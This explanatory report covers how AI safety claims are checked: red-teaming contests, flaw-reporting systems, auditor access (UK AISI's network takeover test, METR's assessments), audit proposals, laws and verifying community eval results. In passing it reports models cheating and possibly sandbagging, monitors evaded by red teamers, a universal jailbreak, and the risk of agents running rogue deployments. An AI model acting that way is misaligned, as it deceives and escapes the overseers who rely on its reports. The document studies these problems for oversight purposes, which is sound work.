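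Participants also choose tasks for points or for fun. At DEF CON they held 2,350 conversations about the hidden credit card number and 191 about whether models treat minority groups inconsistently. In the spring 2025 contest, five people tied for first place with 924 different successes each. That is 44 × 21, so they had presumably produced all 44 target behaviours on 21 of the 22 models. The ranking apparently gave them no reason to look for a second way to produce the same failure.

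Few participants look for some kinds of failure. Participants, like ChatGPT's users, mostly lack the expertise to spot bad advice about viruses, and a three-week contest is poorly suited to discovering that a chatbot makes lonely people more isolated over a year. The late 2025 contest also gave attackers only one turn, which excluded attacks that build up over a conversation. Organisers could pay specialists or follow volunteers for months, but that would be a different kind of study.

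Comparisons between models are more reliable than the success rates themselves. In the late 2025 contest, participants saw the models under random false names, and between 130 and 160 people attacked most of the models. The success rate had no clear link to the number of attackers. The comparisons still need some caution because GPT-5.1 joined halfway through and most models ran without their usual reasoning before answering. In *Lessons from Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel et al., 2024), Microsoft's red team gives the sensible general rule that "AI red teaming is not safety benchmarking".

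### Who controls the findings?

Readers cannot use the DEF CON results to check any developer's claims, because the public data did not label the models by company. OODA Loop's *Findings from the DEFCON31 AI Village Inaugural Generative AI Red Team Challenge* (2024) reprints the summary of the official report. The report's authors included people from Cohere and Google, which both had models in the contest, and corporate partners could review the report before publication. The authors say they worked independently. They also had a good reason not to rank the models, since some companies had supplied research models with little safety training and others products with extra filters.

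Gray Swan named 15 of the 22 models in its spring 2025 contest and withheld the other seven at the developers' request. Attack success rates against those seven ranged from 3.0% to 4.6%, in the middle of the table. Some models in the contest were not yet public, which may explain the requests, but buyers can't use those seven results. The co-sponsoring developers received the full set of attacks, which they could use to test their next models.

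The late 2025 results name all 13 models, which is a clear improvement. But Anthropic proposed that contest and advised on its design, and one of its own models won. The paper's authors also include employees of Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta, but none from Google, which developed the worst-scoring model. This isn't evidence that anyone rigged the contest. Participants didn't know which model they were attacking, a program checked the harmful action in 39 of the 41 scenarios, and British and American government staff advised on the scoring.

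Each developer in that contest received the attacks on its own models and on open-weight ones, while UK AISI and CAISI received all the attacks. Those two government bodies can therefore check the published rates, but the public can't. Developers can also train on the attacks they receive, though Gray Swan plans new scenarios for each contest, which should limit how much that training helps in later contests.

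### Testing without an invitation

Contests give participants permission to attack the models, which people who try the same attacks at home usually don't have. Companies' terms of service generally forbid users to bypass safeguards or request harmful content, and they rarely make an exception for research. The most likely penalty is losing the account. In January 2024, the illustrator Reid Southen and the scientist Gary Marcus wrote in IEEE Spectrum that Midjourney, an image generator, had banned Southen after he showed that it could reproduce frames from films.

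Testers are less likely to be sued than to have their accounts suspended, but legal action is more frightening. A company could sue for breach of its terms, and it is unclear how far American laws on hacking and on bypassing copyright protection apply to AI testing. In March 2024, Longpre, Kapoor, Klyman and colleagues proposed two remedies in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*. Under a legal safe harbour, a company would promise not to sue people who test in good faith and disclose flaws responsibly. Under a technical safe harbour, it would also protect their accounts from suspension. Testers need both, because a promise not to sue doesn't help them keep testing if they can't log in.

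Companies reasonably object that a criminal can also claim to be a researcher. Under the proposal, independent bodies such as universities could vouch for testers, or suspended researchers could get a proper appeal. Vouching would work well for academics but would do less for ordinary users with good ideas.

*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025), by many of the same researchers, recommends three changes. Testers would file standardised flaw reports and follow rules of conduct. Companies would run programmes that accept reports of a broad range of flaws and protect the people who submit them. A shared system would pass the reports to everyone affected.

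Companies have met some of these demands. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI all have channels for outside reports. In November 2026, OpenAI raised its top reward for exceptional critical flaws to nearly $172,000, as Ticong (2026) reported in *OpenAI Expands AI Security Testing and Raises Bug Bounties*. A person who reports one such flaw could earn as much as the 161 winners of the spring 2025 contest received in total.

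Each programme permits only the testing within its scope. Longpre and colleagues, who described FLARE-AI in 2026, found that the main Anthropic and Google programmes and OpenAI's bounty covered vulnerabilities, while OpenAI had a separate form for harmful content. Google's programme accepted three of the four kinds of prompt attack that Google recognised. A programme that rewards people for finding security flaws doesn't necessarily permit them to test whether a chatbot encourages self-harm. The researchers still called safe-harbour protection essential and warned that better reporting forms would not settle questions of liability. Testers can avoid the risk of losing an account by running an open-weight model on their own machine, although the model's licence may still restrict some uses.

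### How a report reaches developers

Reporting a flaw can be difficult. Longpre and colleagues compared 12 reporting channels and found forms with seven to 53 fields. Only three allowed anonymous reports. Many of the AI researchers they spoke to didn't know that the OpenAI and Anthropic channels existed.

The problem is worse when a flaw affects several companies' models, as with the attacks that worked on nine models. The researchers found little evidence that developers pass reports to their competitors. Someone who wants to warn Anthropic, Google and OpenAI about the same vulnerability has to fill in 17 or 18 required fields across three forms that ask for slightly different information.

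FLARE-AI replaces this with a single form of up to 30 fields, six of them required. It begins with three yes-or-no questions: whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone with bad intentions could use it, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. The answers determine which further questions appear. The reporter then names the affected systems, and FLARE-AI suggests recipients, such as developers, security agencies and public incident databases. It sends them all the same report in a format their software can read. The reporter can also download the report without sending it to anyone, since FLARE-AI doesn't store reports.

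FLARE-AI asks about abuse material to protect the reporter. Possessing such images can be a crime even for someone who only wants to document a fault, so if a report involves them, FLARE-AI stops the normal process and directs the person to the proper authorities. Few of the existing forms gave guidance on this.

Longpre and colleagues consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations, and some security researchers tried early versions of FLARE-AI by reporting real flaws they had found. The team has not yet measured whether the system leads to more reports or faster repairs. Using it is voluntary, and a company that receives a report may still do nothing about it. A public record of which reports a company received and which flaws it fixed would give readers better grounds for trust than the form itself.

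### What contests cost

Prizes cost only about $2.80 per failure found in the spring 2025 contest, $4.60 in the late 2025 contest and $5 at DEF CON. Running the models for 1.8 million attempts would also cost about $110,000, at the six cents per answer estimated earlier for an expensive model. Many of the models were cheaper, but agents cost more per attempt.

Checking the results by hand could easily cost more than the prizes. If a person spent three minutes on each of the 67,634 submissions in the late 2025 contest, checking them all would take about 3,400 hours. At $50 an hour, that would cost $169,000, more than four times the prize money. Organisers therefore use automated judges. People could check a random 1,000 of the judges' verdicts for only about $2,500, which would show how often the judges were wrong.

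Participants do much of the work unpaid. More than 1,800 people in the spring 2025 contest won nothing, while the top ten won about $53,700, nearly a third of the prize money. Volunteers may enjoy the work or learn from it, but a safety programme that relies on unpaid labour will lose people when the novelty wears off.

Some of the work is also unpleasant, because participants often have to read a harmful answer to know whether their attack succeeded. Kenyan workers who labelled violent and sexual text for an OpenAI contractor told Time in 2023 that the job had left them mentally scarred. A contestant who chooses the tasks and can stop at any time runs less risk than someone paid to read such text all day, and tasks about simulated purchases or emails are fairly harmless. But DEF CON's tasks included getting models to excuse honour killings and child marriage. Organisers who set such tasks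 should warn participants beforehand, let them choose other tasks without losing their chance of a prize, and offer support afterwards, including to the staff who review submissions.

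## What can auditors see that users cannot?

Auditors can test a model before its release and with its safeguards off, read the company's internal records, and question its staff. This lets them check claims that users can't, such as claims about how dangerous a model would be without its filters or how much AI is speeding up the company's research. In return, the company usually decides what auditors see and how much of it they may publish, so readers may get an auditor's conclusions without the supporting evidence.

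### Six kinds of access

Each kind of access helps with a different claim.

| Access that ordinary users lack | Claim it helps to check |
|---|---|
| Models before release | The model is safe enough to launch |
| Versions without safeguards | The model couldn't do serious harm even if someone got past its safeguards |
| Recorded reasoning | The model didn't hold back during tests |
| Internal data and documents | AI isn't yet speeding up the company's research beyond a set threshold |
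| Internal systems | Monitoring would catch an agent that misbehaved inside the company |
| Staff | The published account matches what people at the company believe |

Users of open-weight models already have some of this access. They can remove a model's safeguards and read all of its reasoning, but they can't see inside the company that built it. Few auditors get all six kinds of access, and the two best-documented recent audits relied on almost opposite kinds. UK AISI used a model to attack a test network and needed no company records, while an assessment of Anthropic's research used company records and involved no model testing.

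### A simulated company network

On December 1, 2026, UK AISI published the results of a test in which OpenAI's models tried to take over a simulated company network called Zero Energy. According to Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026), the institute spent five months designing, building and securing the network. It worked with the security firm SpecterOps, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design. Unlike earlier test networks, this one contained no deliberate weakness for models to find.

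| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs, so its success rate on this network is at least 78%, with 95% confidence (0.05^(1/12) ≈ 0.78). But the runs all used one network, so they are much weaker evidence about other networks. Nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave the models more access at the start than the institute had intended. A real attacker might not have these advantages. GPT-5.6 Sol's failure suggests that the network was still hard to break into, at least if that model had the same extra access.

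OpenAI had already rated GPT-6.2 Astra "Critical" for cyber capability, and UK AISI said the results supported that rating. The audit therefore confirmed a developer's unfavorable finding about its own model. It didn't test whether the public product is safe. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (UK AISI, 2026) warns that the results don't reflect performance with safeguards on. The audit also didn't compare OpenAI with its rivals, whose models the institute expects to test later.

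From November 10 to 13, UK AISI tested a pre-release version of GPT-6.2 Astra with the cyber safeguards off. OpenAI's ordinary customers can't get such a version, so they couldn't have run the test themselves, though many companies and some individuals could afford it. At the median cost per run, all 12 runs would come to about $2,000. A customer who tried the public product on a similar network would mostly learn how often the safeguards intervened.

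The $168 leaves out the cost of the network. If three people had worked on it full time for five months at $50 an hour, their labour would have cost about $120,000. A security firm might already own a suitable practice network, but it would still need access to OpenAI's newest model. Its best substitute would be an open-weight model, which it could test without anyone's permission. That test would show what freely available models can do, but it wouldn't measure the capabilities of OpenAI's model.

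### Hidden reasoning and internal monitoring

A low score on a dangerous task is reassuring only if the model was trying. Many reasoning models write out their thinking before they answer, but companies often show customers only a summary of it. Auditors who can read the original are more likely to spot a model that is failing on purpose.

In 2025, METR, a non-profit that tests advanced AI models, used AI to review GPT-5's reasoning and concluded that the model was unlikely to be strategically underperforming. The review also found many cases of cheating, according to METR's *Progress Report* (2025). This is useful evidence but not proof, because a model's written reasoning may leave out what drives its behaviour.

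OpenAI also answered METR's "assurance checklist", and METR says the answers made it more confident that its results were not misleading. The answers are only the company's word, given in private, but they commit the company on specific points, and a false answer to a direct question is harder to excuse than a vague paragraph in a system card.

Auditors can also attack a company's internal systems. In March 2026, METR announced that one of its employees had spent three weeks trying to defeat part of Anthropic's monitoring of its own agents and had found several new vulnerabilities. In October, one employee each from METR and Redwood Research, another safety organisation, reported similar results after three weeks at OpenAI.

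These findings affect how readers should interpret company figures such as Anthropic's rate of under 0.01% for Mythos 5.1 working around internal safety checks, which counts only the cases that monitoring caught. If monitoring caught nine in ten cases, the true rate would be only slightly higher, but if it caught one in 100, the true rate could approach 1%. Anthropic may well have fixed the vulnerabilities from March before it measured the rate. Users can't check this, but a returning auditor could try the same attacks again.

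### Agents inside four companies

METR used several kinds of access at once for its first Frontier Risk Report, published in May 2026. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let it use their most capable internal models and gave it non-public information, including how they used those models themselves. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), the risk report concluded that AI agents inside AI companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", METR's term for a group of agents that run autonomously without people knowing.

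No test of a public chatbot could have supported or refuted this, because it depends on what agents inside the company can do, what they are allowed to do and who watches them. Working with four companies also let METR examine a risk across much of the industry, while each company could normally see only its own agents.

"Plausibly" here means that METR could not rule out a rogue deployment, not that one had happened. The finding also covers only the four companies that agreed to take part, which did not include xAI. A developer with weak internal controls would have good reason to decline.

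### How fast is Anthropic's research speeding up?

METR's next large assessment covered only Anthropic. Between August 12 and October 29, 2026, METR staff studied whether AI was speeding up the company's work on building better AI. Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for this kind of acceleration because it could bring dangerous abilities sooner than outsiders expect. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the work took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people and included about 15 interviews. METR took no payment, but Anthropic supplied free tokens, which METR mostly used to analyse data.

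Anthropic gave METR benchmark scores for unreleased models, training metrics, figures on computing power and headcount, and forecasts for a future model. It could turn down individual requests. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR neither asked for nor received access to the unreleased models, so it relied on Anthropic's scores for them.

Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They would not have been surprised if the rate were closer to 1.3 or 3 times as fast. Much of the public evidence comes from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score.

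| Analysis | Speed compared with the earlier period |
|---|---|
| Main estimate | 1.9 times |
| 95% interval for the main estimate | 1.5 to 2.8 times |
| Range under other reasonable assumptions | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| With models from all developers included | 1.4 times |

The 95% interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, not the choice of models or the assumptions about how hard the tasks are, which can move the estimate from almost no acceleration to nearly a tripling. Most of these alternatives fit the data about equally well. METR offers two explanations for why the figure is lower when all developers are included. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate the later improvement, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

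The scores of unreleased models make it much harder to believe that AI progress jumped once, with Claude Mythos, and otherwise continued at its old pace. Someone looking only at public models could still argue this, as Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. An outsider with unlimited money could have tested every public model and still missed the evidence against it.

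Interviews helped METR interpret the numbers. One researcher said that people used to skip experiments that took a day or two to set up, and that with AI they now try far more ideas. Another thought hiring was probably the largest cause of the speed-up. In informal Slack polls, staff said on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR rightly treated this as very loose evidence, since researchers who set up an experiment in minutes may still wait days for a training run. METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, but calls this substantially uncertain.

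### What Anthropic removed

For its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR had sole control over its methods and conclusions and could publish its overall conclusions freely. Anthropic could redact any non-public information, and the report states that Anthropic "redacted a majority of the evidence we found most informative". METR kept the right to disclose that redactions had taken place and whether its findings depended on them. It also published a table of important evidence it could and couldn't discuss.

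Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other AI developers go faster. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. The explanation is reasonable, since competitors would be interested in a detailed account of how a leading company speeds up its research, but the redactions also suit Anthropic commercially. Readers can't tell whether Anthropic removed more than it needed to, and METR is fair to say that they must rely on METR's judgement "much more than would be ideal".

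The table of redactions is still useful. Without it, readers might have taken the 1.9 estimate for METR's main evidence and decided that a range of 1.1 to 2.9 was too wide to support any conclusion. They now know that METR had other evidence, although they can't weigh it. Mowshowitz suggests that Congress should demand the full version. That would let a second group check METR's judgement without giving the details to competitors, provided someone in the group could understand those details.

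With access to unredacted documents, METR also saw a gap between Anthropic's public and private statements. In the public version of its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa reports that Anthropic was less sure in the private version. Its central estimate there was just below two, which it thought was more likely too high than too low, but it also considered a true figure above two plausible. METR calculated from numbers in the private report that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97.

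The public report's statement that the acceleration was "less than two" was literally true of the figure, 1.97, but it was misleading because nobody can measure this kind of acceleration precisely enough to tell 1.97 from 2. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. Someone with only the public report could not have noticed the problem.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from its models as of mid-July were low. But METR thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Five days after METR published the review, Anthropic said in an amended stock-market filing that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress. It based this decision on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not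 on what it had observed from current ones. The timing suggests that the review may have influenced Anthropic, but the company might have made the same decision anyway.

### Checking a company's work or testing independently

The review of the August report and the wider assessment are different kinds of audit. A reviewer starts from the company's argument and checks whether the evidence supports it, while an auditor running an independent test chooses the question and the method.

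A review is a good way to find weak reasoning. METR (2026) examined Anthropic's February 2026 report on the same subject and judged that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had surveyed staff about how they used its models, and METR thought the survey gave little evidence about the overall risk, partly because of the small sample and how Anthropic framed the questions. METR reached this view without a new experiment, but an ordinary reader had only Anthropic's published summary of the survey.

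Reviews are limited because the auditor mostly sees what the company chose to measure. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic shared both redacted and unredacted drafts of its argument that two Claude models posed very little risk of sabotage, which let METR check that the redactions were not hiding a problem in the argument. But METR acknowledged at the time that its practices would not withstand a developer who set out to game the review. Such a developer could leave a bad result out of the unredacted draft too.

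UK AISI's network test avoids much of this problem. *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes a test designed around the institute's own question, whether a model could find and exploit a way into a well-designed network by itself. OpenAI had no say in what counted as success, because the models either took over the network or did not. But the institute got the model from OpenAI and had to trust that it was the one OpenAI planned to release. A company that wanted a low score could in principle supply a weaker version, though in this case the model succeeded every time.

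The November assessment falls between the two. METR chose its own methods and ran many versions of the analysis, but nearly all the data on unreleased models came from Anthropic. METR could partly check that data against public benchmark results for released models. For the rest, it relied on interviews and on checking whether the company's records agreed with each other.

Testing a model without the developer's help is also much easier if the weights are public. METR lists 15 reports on particular models or groups of models, and it worked with the developers on 12 of them. The three it produced without any company involvement were all about DeepSeek and Qwen models, whose Chinese developers publish the weights.

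### Time, money and permission

Even a skilled government institute may not get to test the final version of a model properly. Before OpenAI released GPT-5.5 in 2026, UK AISI's experts spent six hours attacking its cyber safeguards and found a universal jailbreak. OpenAI said it had fixed the problem, and that red teamers it had brought in confirmed that the final version blocked every verified high-severity cyber jailbreak. But UK AISI could not properly verify the final version, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026), which concludes that the public had only OpenAI's word that the product was safe to release.

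A retest need not have taken long. Suppose that experts find such jailbreaks at a steady rate, one every six hours on average. If the fix had changed nothing, the chance of finding none in T hours would be

e^(−T/6),

which is about 5% for 18 hours. So a few experts could have checked in a day whether the fix made any difference. Showing that a jailbreak now took at least ten times as long to find would require about 180 hours without a success. The six-hour figure comes from one success, so the true average could be a good deal longer, and a careful retest would need more time. But it would still be a matter of weeks at most, not months.

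Testers often have less time than that. In April 2025, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had recently given staff and outside groups just days to test models, compared with several months previously. UK AISI had four days with GPT-6.2 Astra in November 2026, which was enough for 12 runs because it could run many attempts in parallel. Four days is less likely to be enough for people to read long transcripts, notice something like the setup error, correct it and start again. A company under pressure to launch has little reason to extend the deadline, particularly if the early results look good.

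Auditors can also depend on developers financially. Trajectory Labs tested safeguards for Anthropic under a contract and presumably wants another. METR refuses payment for its risk assessments, but it accepts free access and tokens from companies including OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. It can afford to refuse payment because it raised commitments of about $71 million in six months, but most small audit firms could not afford to do the same.

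An auditor that refuses payment still depends on developers to grant access voluntarily, so it has some reason to soften a harsh finding even if nobody asks it to. METR's record is somewhat reassuring. In May 2026 it published its finding that Anthropic's February report did not support the report's own conclusion, and in August Anthropic gave METR more access than METR had expected. But this is one company's behaviour over a few months, and Anthropic has more to gain than most developers from looking open.

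Companies also have a legitimate worry about letting auditors in, because each organisation with access to secret information is another target for thieves. In August 2026, METR disclosed that attackers had stolen a key it used to access public models and had later probed its systems. METR believes the attackers reached no sensitive information. The incident helps explain why a company would rather show auditors some documents on its own premises than send out copies.

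### A proposal for graded audits

In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues proposed a way to make these arrangements less dependent on each company's goodwill. Every audit would be given one of four AI Assurance Levels, according to how much the auditor had to take on trust. The first level matches the best current practice. At the second, which they recommend as a near-term goal for the leading companies, the auditor sees more non-public information, relies less on what the company says, and examines the company as a whole. At the fourth, the auditor could rule out significant deception by the company. The researchers say nobody can yet carry out an audit at the third or fourth level.

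The levels would help readers most with verdicts they can't check. "Independently audited" could mean that someone read a system card or that someone spent three months inside the company, and a stated level would at least separate the two. Under the plan, a conclusion also lapses automatically if the company changes the model or its safeguards in a way that undermines an assumption of the audit. For GPT-5.5, a finding about the version UK AISI attacked would have lapsed as soon as OpenAI changed the safeguards, and it would have been clear that the new version still needed a test.

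To protect their independence, auditors would disclose their financial ties, work under standard terms, and wait before moving between auditing and industry jobs. The auditors, not the company, would choose what to measure. The company could correct factual errors but not influence the conclusions. A non-profit "auditor of auditors", with standards approved by the government, could revoke the accreditation of auditors who did poor work.

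The model for that last body is the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which the United States created in 2002 after the collapse of the energy company Enron. Enron's accounts had passed their audits, and its auditor, Arthur Andersen, was also earning large consulting fees from it. Financial auditing is therefore both an example to follow and a warning. If AI companies choose and pay their auditors, the auditors who ask the fewest awkward questions may get the most work. Brundage and colleagues recognise this danger and call for exploring other ways to pay auditors, but the plan will have a serious weakness until someone finds one that works.

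A second objection is that auditors don't yet have agreed standards for judging AI safety. An accountant can compare a company's books with detailed rules that took decades to develop. An AI auditor can confirm that a company followed its own safety policy, but the policy may be weak, and experts disagree about how much risk is acceptable. The researchers propose that auditors also apply regulations and industry best practice, and they warn that audits could become a box-ticking exercise. That seems most likely if governments require audits before the standards are agreed.

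Audits would also be a heavier burden on small developers. METR's work at Anthropic took roughly 1,100 hours (2.5 people for 11 weeks of 40 hours). At $150 an hour, that is about $165,000, plus the time of Anthropic's own staff. Anthropic can easily afford this, but it would be a significant expense for a university group or a small company that releases an open-weight model. The proposal applies to models no more than a year behind the best, which could include some from developers with far less money than the leading companies. A government could exempt the smallest developers or pay for their audits.

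Several of the paper's authors work for organisations that assess AI systems, including METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which would probably get more work if audits became normal. These organisations also know better than most how little auditors currently get to see. Their interest is a good reason to scrutinise the recommendation to expand audits. It gives little reason to doubt their description of how audits work now, because that description is unflattering to their own profession.

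### What the law requires

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, goes furthest in giving outside evaluators access. It is voluntary, but companies can follow it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Companies that sign its safety chapter agree to have qualified independent evaluators test models that could pose risks on a very large scale. The two main exceptions are for models similar to one already shown to be safe and for companies that have searched for a suitable evaluator and failed to find one.

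After release, those companies also agree to give outside evaluators free access to the most capable version of the model, to its reasoning, and to the version with the fewest safeguards, where these exist. This covers two of the kinds of access that matter most for assessing dangerous abilities, but it does not include the company's internal research data, which METR needed for its assessment of Anthropic.

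California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires much less. Large developers must publish a safety framework that describes how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks. When they release a new frontier model, they must also disclose how far outside evaluators took part. The law doesn't require outside evaluation, so a company could comply by reporting that it had none, although the public would at least know this. An Illinois bill would build on SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act by adding checks that companies follow their own safety policies. AVERI, the institute where Brundage works, endorsed the bill, according to Transformer.

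At the start of December 2026, Congress had three major AI proposals before it, and none had become law. According to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet*, published that month, each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. Rep. Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards, while Sen. Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before an advanced model's release. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies.

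Permanent evaluators would solve the problem of the four-day test, and they could check the final version of a model's safeguards without waiting for an invitation. They might also grow too close to the people they work with, as inspectors in other industries sometimes have. Most of the draft's measures would take 18 months to start. Until a law like this passes, American companies can largely decide which auditors to admit, and, as Transformer complained about GPT-5.5, they have no obligation to act on what the auditors find.

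## Can people who ran no test rely on other users' results?

People who ran no test can rely on other users' results to the extent that somebody could have caught a false one. The person who runs a test can read the answers, but everyone else has to trust that person, who may have misconfigured the software, hoped for a particular outcome or taken money to report one. Published logs and random reruns reduce the trust required with little extra work, and two newer methods can prove which model and test produced a score.

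### What a second-hand result is worth

In an earlier example, a model that deserved its safety claim passed a hard test 99% of the time, and one that didn't passed 10% of the time. Someone who runs that test and sees a pass can multiply the odds in the model's favour by 9.9. Now suppose that a share g of the people who post results would report a pass whatever happened. For a reader, the ratio falls to

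(g + (1 − g) × 0.99) / (g + (1 − g) × 0.10).

If a fifth of posters are unreliable in this way (g = 20%), the ratio is about 3.5, and a reader who started at even odds ends up 78% confident instead of 91%. The ratio can never exceed 1/g, so even a perfect test would multiply the reader's odds by only five. Readers may therefore gain more from better checks on testers than from a more accurate test.

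### Community Evals

In February 2026 Hugging Face launched a system for collecting users' scores. It described the system in Hugging Face's *Community Evals* (2026), and the rules are in Hugging Face's *Evaluation Results*. It works in four steps:

1. The maintainer of a benchmark adds a file to its page that specifies how to run it, in a format based on Inspect, and asks Hugging Face to approve it.
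2. Someone runs the test and writes the score in a small file for the model's page. The file has to name only the benchmark, the task and the score. The date, the settings and a link to the logs are optional.
3. Developers can add scores to their own models' pages. Anyone else can propose a score, which appears with a "community" label without waiting for the developer's approval.
4. Hugging Face collects all the scores into a ranking on the benchmark's page.

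A score gets a "verified" badge if the test ran with Inspect on Hugging Face's own computing service. The launch post's claim that these badges "prove that the results can be reproduced" is a little too strong, because nobody has to run the test twice. The badge is good evidence that the tester didn't invent the number, but it doesn't show that the model was never trained on the questions, that the grader was right, or that the tester posted the first run rather than the best of ten.

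A model's developer can remove a disputed community score by closing the proposal, and benchmark maintainers can hide a model from their ranking. Both powers help remove mistakes, but a developer can also use the first to remove accurate scores it dislikes. Suppose ten users run a 400-prompt test on a model that handles 95% of such prompts safely. They all report their results honestly, but the developer removes the five lowest scores. The remaining scores would average about 0.8 percentage points too high.

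The system has so far done little for safety claims. It started with a shortlist of four benchmarks. OpenEvals' *Official Benchmarks Leaderboard 2026* covers 11, in mathematics, knowledge, coding, vision, agents and language, and has no safety category. In a discussion thread called *New Benchmark Dataset*, Hugging Face staff said they were limiting the number of benchmarks for now, and that tests requiring custom code couldn't run yet. Many agent safety tests need custom code. Scores also appear on a model's Hugging Face page, so the system can't show results for most closed products.

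Hugging Face's documentation doesn't state how many scores have the badge. Its *Accessing Benchmark Leaderboard Data* describes a public "verified" field on every entry in a ranking, so anyone could count the badged scores.

### Why logs are worth more than scores

Also in February 2026, the EvalEval Coalition, a group of researchers from many institutions, started a shared database that accepts results from any source. The database supplied most of the results that Reuel and colleagues studied. *Every Eval Ever* (Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) describes its format. Each record states who ran the test, which model they tested, how they accessed it, the settings they used, and what the score means. An optional second file holds every prompt, answer and grade.

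The database has grown to about 229,000 results, according to EvalEval Coalition's *Cross-post Every Eval Ever results to Hugging Face*. IBM Research's *Bringing a common language to AI evaluation* estimates that reproducing them would cost up to $370,000. A developer can remove an unwelcome score on Hugging Face but not from the database, where nobody can delete or quietly overwrite a record. The database also keeps conflicting scores side by side. Testers have reported both 63.7 and 48.8 for the same Llama model on MMLU, a general knowledge test, because they used different harnesses.

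The database's automatic checks cover a record's format but not its accuracy, so an invented score in the right format would pass. The coalition also puts a "verified" checkmark on results that an organisation submits through its own account. This checkmark confirms who submitted the result, and it means something quite different from Hugging Face's badge of the same name.

The optional file is the most useful part, as Batzner and colleagues found when they reran three models on 14 benchmarks and compared the answers with HELM's official records. On one benchmark, the two runs had used different questions despite following the same recipe. On another, the official record contained blank answers from the model Pythia, all scored as zero, while the new run produced real answers. A refusal test might well count a blank answer as safe, so the same fault could make a model look safer. A reader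 who had only the score couldn't discover such a fault.

Logs differ in how much they record. *Agent-Safety Evaluations as Load-Bearing Evidence* (Solozobov, 2026) scored agent logs on whether they held enough evidence to reconstruct a decision. Four inputs that looked alike scored between 0.458 and 0.833 out of 1. None of the logs it scored met the conditions for replaying a decision under changed circumstances. Four inputs are too few to show what is typical. Still, if someone claims that a monitor stopped a dangerous agent, the log should include the input the monitor received.

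A dishonest tester can forge a log too, perhaps by having another model write the answers. But forging 400 believable answers is harder than making up one number, and a sceptic can check each one.

### Catching false results with a few reruns

If a fraction f of submitted results is false, the chance that k random reruns include at least one of them is

1 − (1 − f)^k.

If f is 10%, 22 reruns give about a 90% chance. The table uses the earlier estimates of $25.20 and $0.14 for one run of a 400-prompt refusal test.

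| Share of results that are false | Reruns for a 90% chance of catching one | Cost at the higher price | Cost at the lower price |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 11 | $277 | $1.54 |
| 10% | 22 | $554 | $3.08 |
| 5% | 45 | $1,134 | $6.30 |
| 1% | 230 | $5,796 | $32.20 |

Random checks are more useful for deterring false results than for finding them, because catching one doesn't reveal which of the others are false. If organisers rerun a random fifth of all results, a person who posts ten false ones has an 89% chance of having at least one checked, and the organisers can then re-examine everything else from that account.

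These figures assume that a rerun always exposes a false result, but honest runs also differ from each other. If answers were independent, the difference between two runs of the 400-prompt test on a model that is safe 95% of the time would have a standard deviation of about 1.5 percentage points. A checker who raised an alarm at the usual 5% significance level would have a 68% chance of at least one false alarm in 22 honest reruns. Lowering that chance to 5% would mean ignoring any gap below about 4.7 points.

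A careful cheat could stay under that limit. If someone adds three points to an honest score, a rerun would exceed the limit only about 14% of the time. With d as the chance that a rerun exposes a false result, the formula becomes

1 − (1 − fd)^k,

and the chance of catching a cheat in 22 reruns drops from 90% to about 26%. Spot checks are therefore good at finding invented scores and poor at finding slightly improved ones.

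Logs also help here, because a checker can compare individual answers. On WikiFact, a test of factual knowledge, Batzner and colleagues found that their reruns matched the official scores on about 92% of items. A forged log could have the right total score and still stand out because it matched on only 70% of items. For a closed product, though, a mismatch may just mean that the company has changed the model since the first run.

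Organisers can also check the testers. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) notes that volunteer computing projects, which send work to strangers' computers, cut errors with little extra work by including tasks whose answers they already knew. A benchmark's organisers could similarly ask each tester to run an unnamed model whose score the organisers had already measured. This would expose broken software quickly, but it would be less effective against a tester who reports honestly on unnamed models and lies about one company's.

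### Proving a score with mathematics

A cryptographic proof lets a reader check a computation without repeating it. South, Camuto and colleagues (2024), in *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs*, applied this to benchmarks. The developer publishes a fingerprint of the model's parameters, a short code that would change if the parameters did. It then runs the benchmark and attaches a proof that a model with that fingerprint produced each answer. Anyone can check the proofs in seconds without seeing the parameters. A customer can later challenge the developer to prove that the same model answered a particular question.

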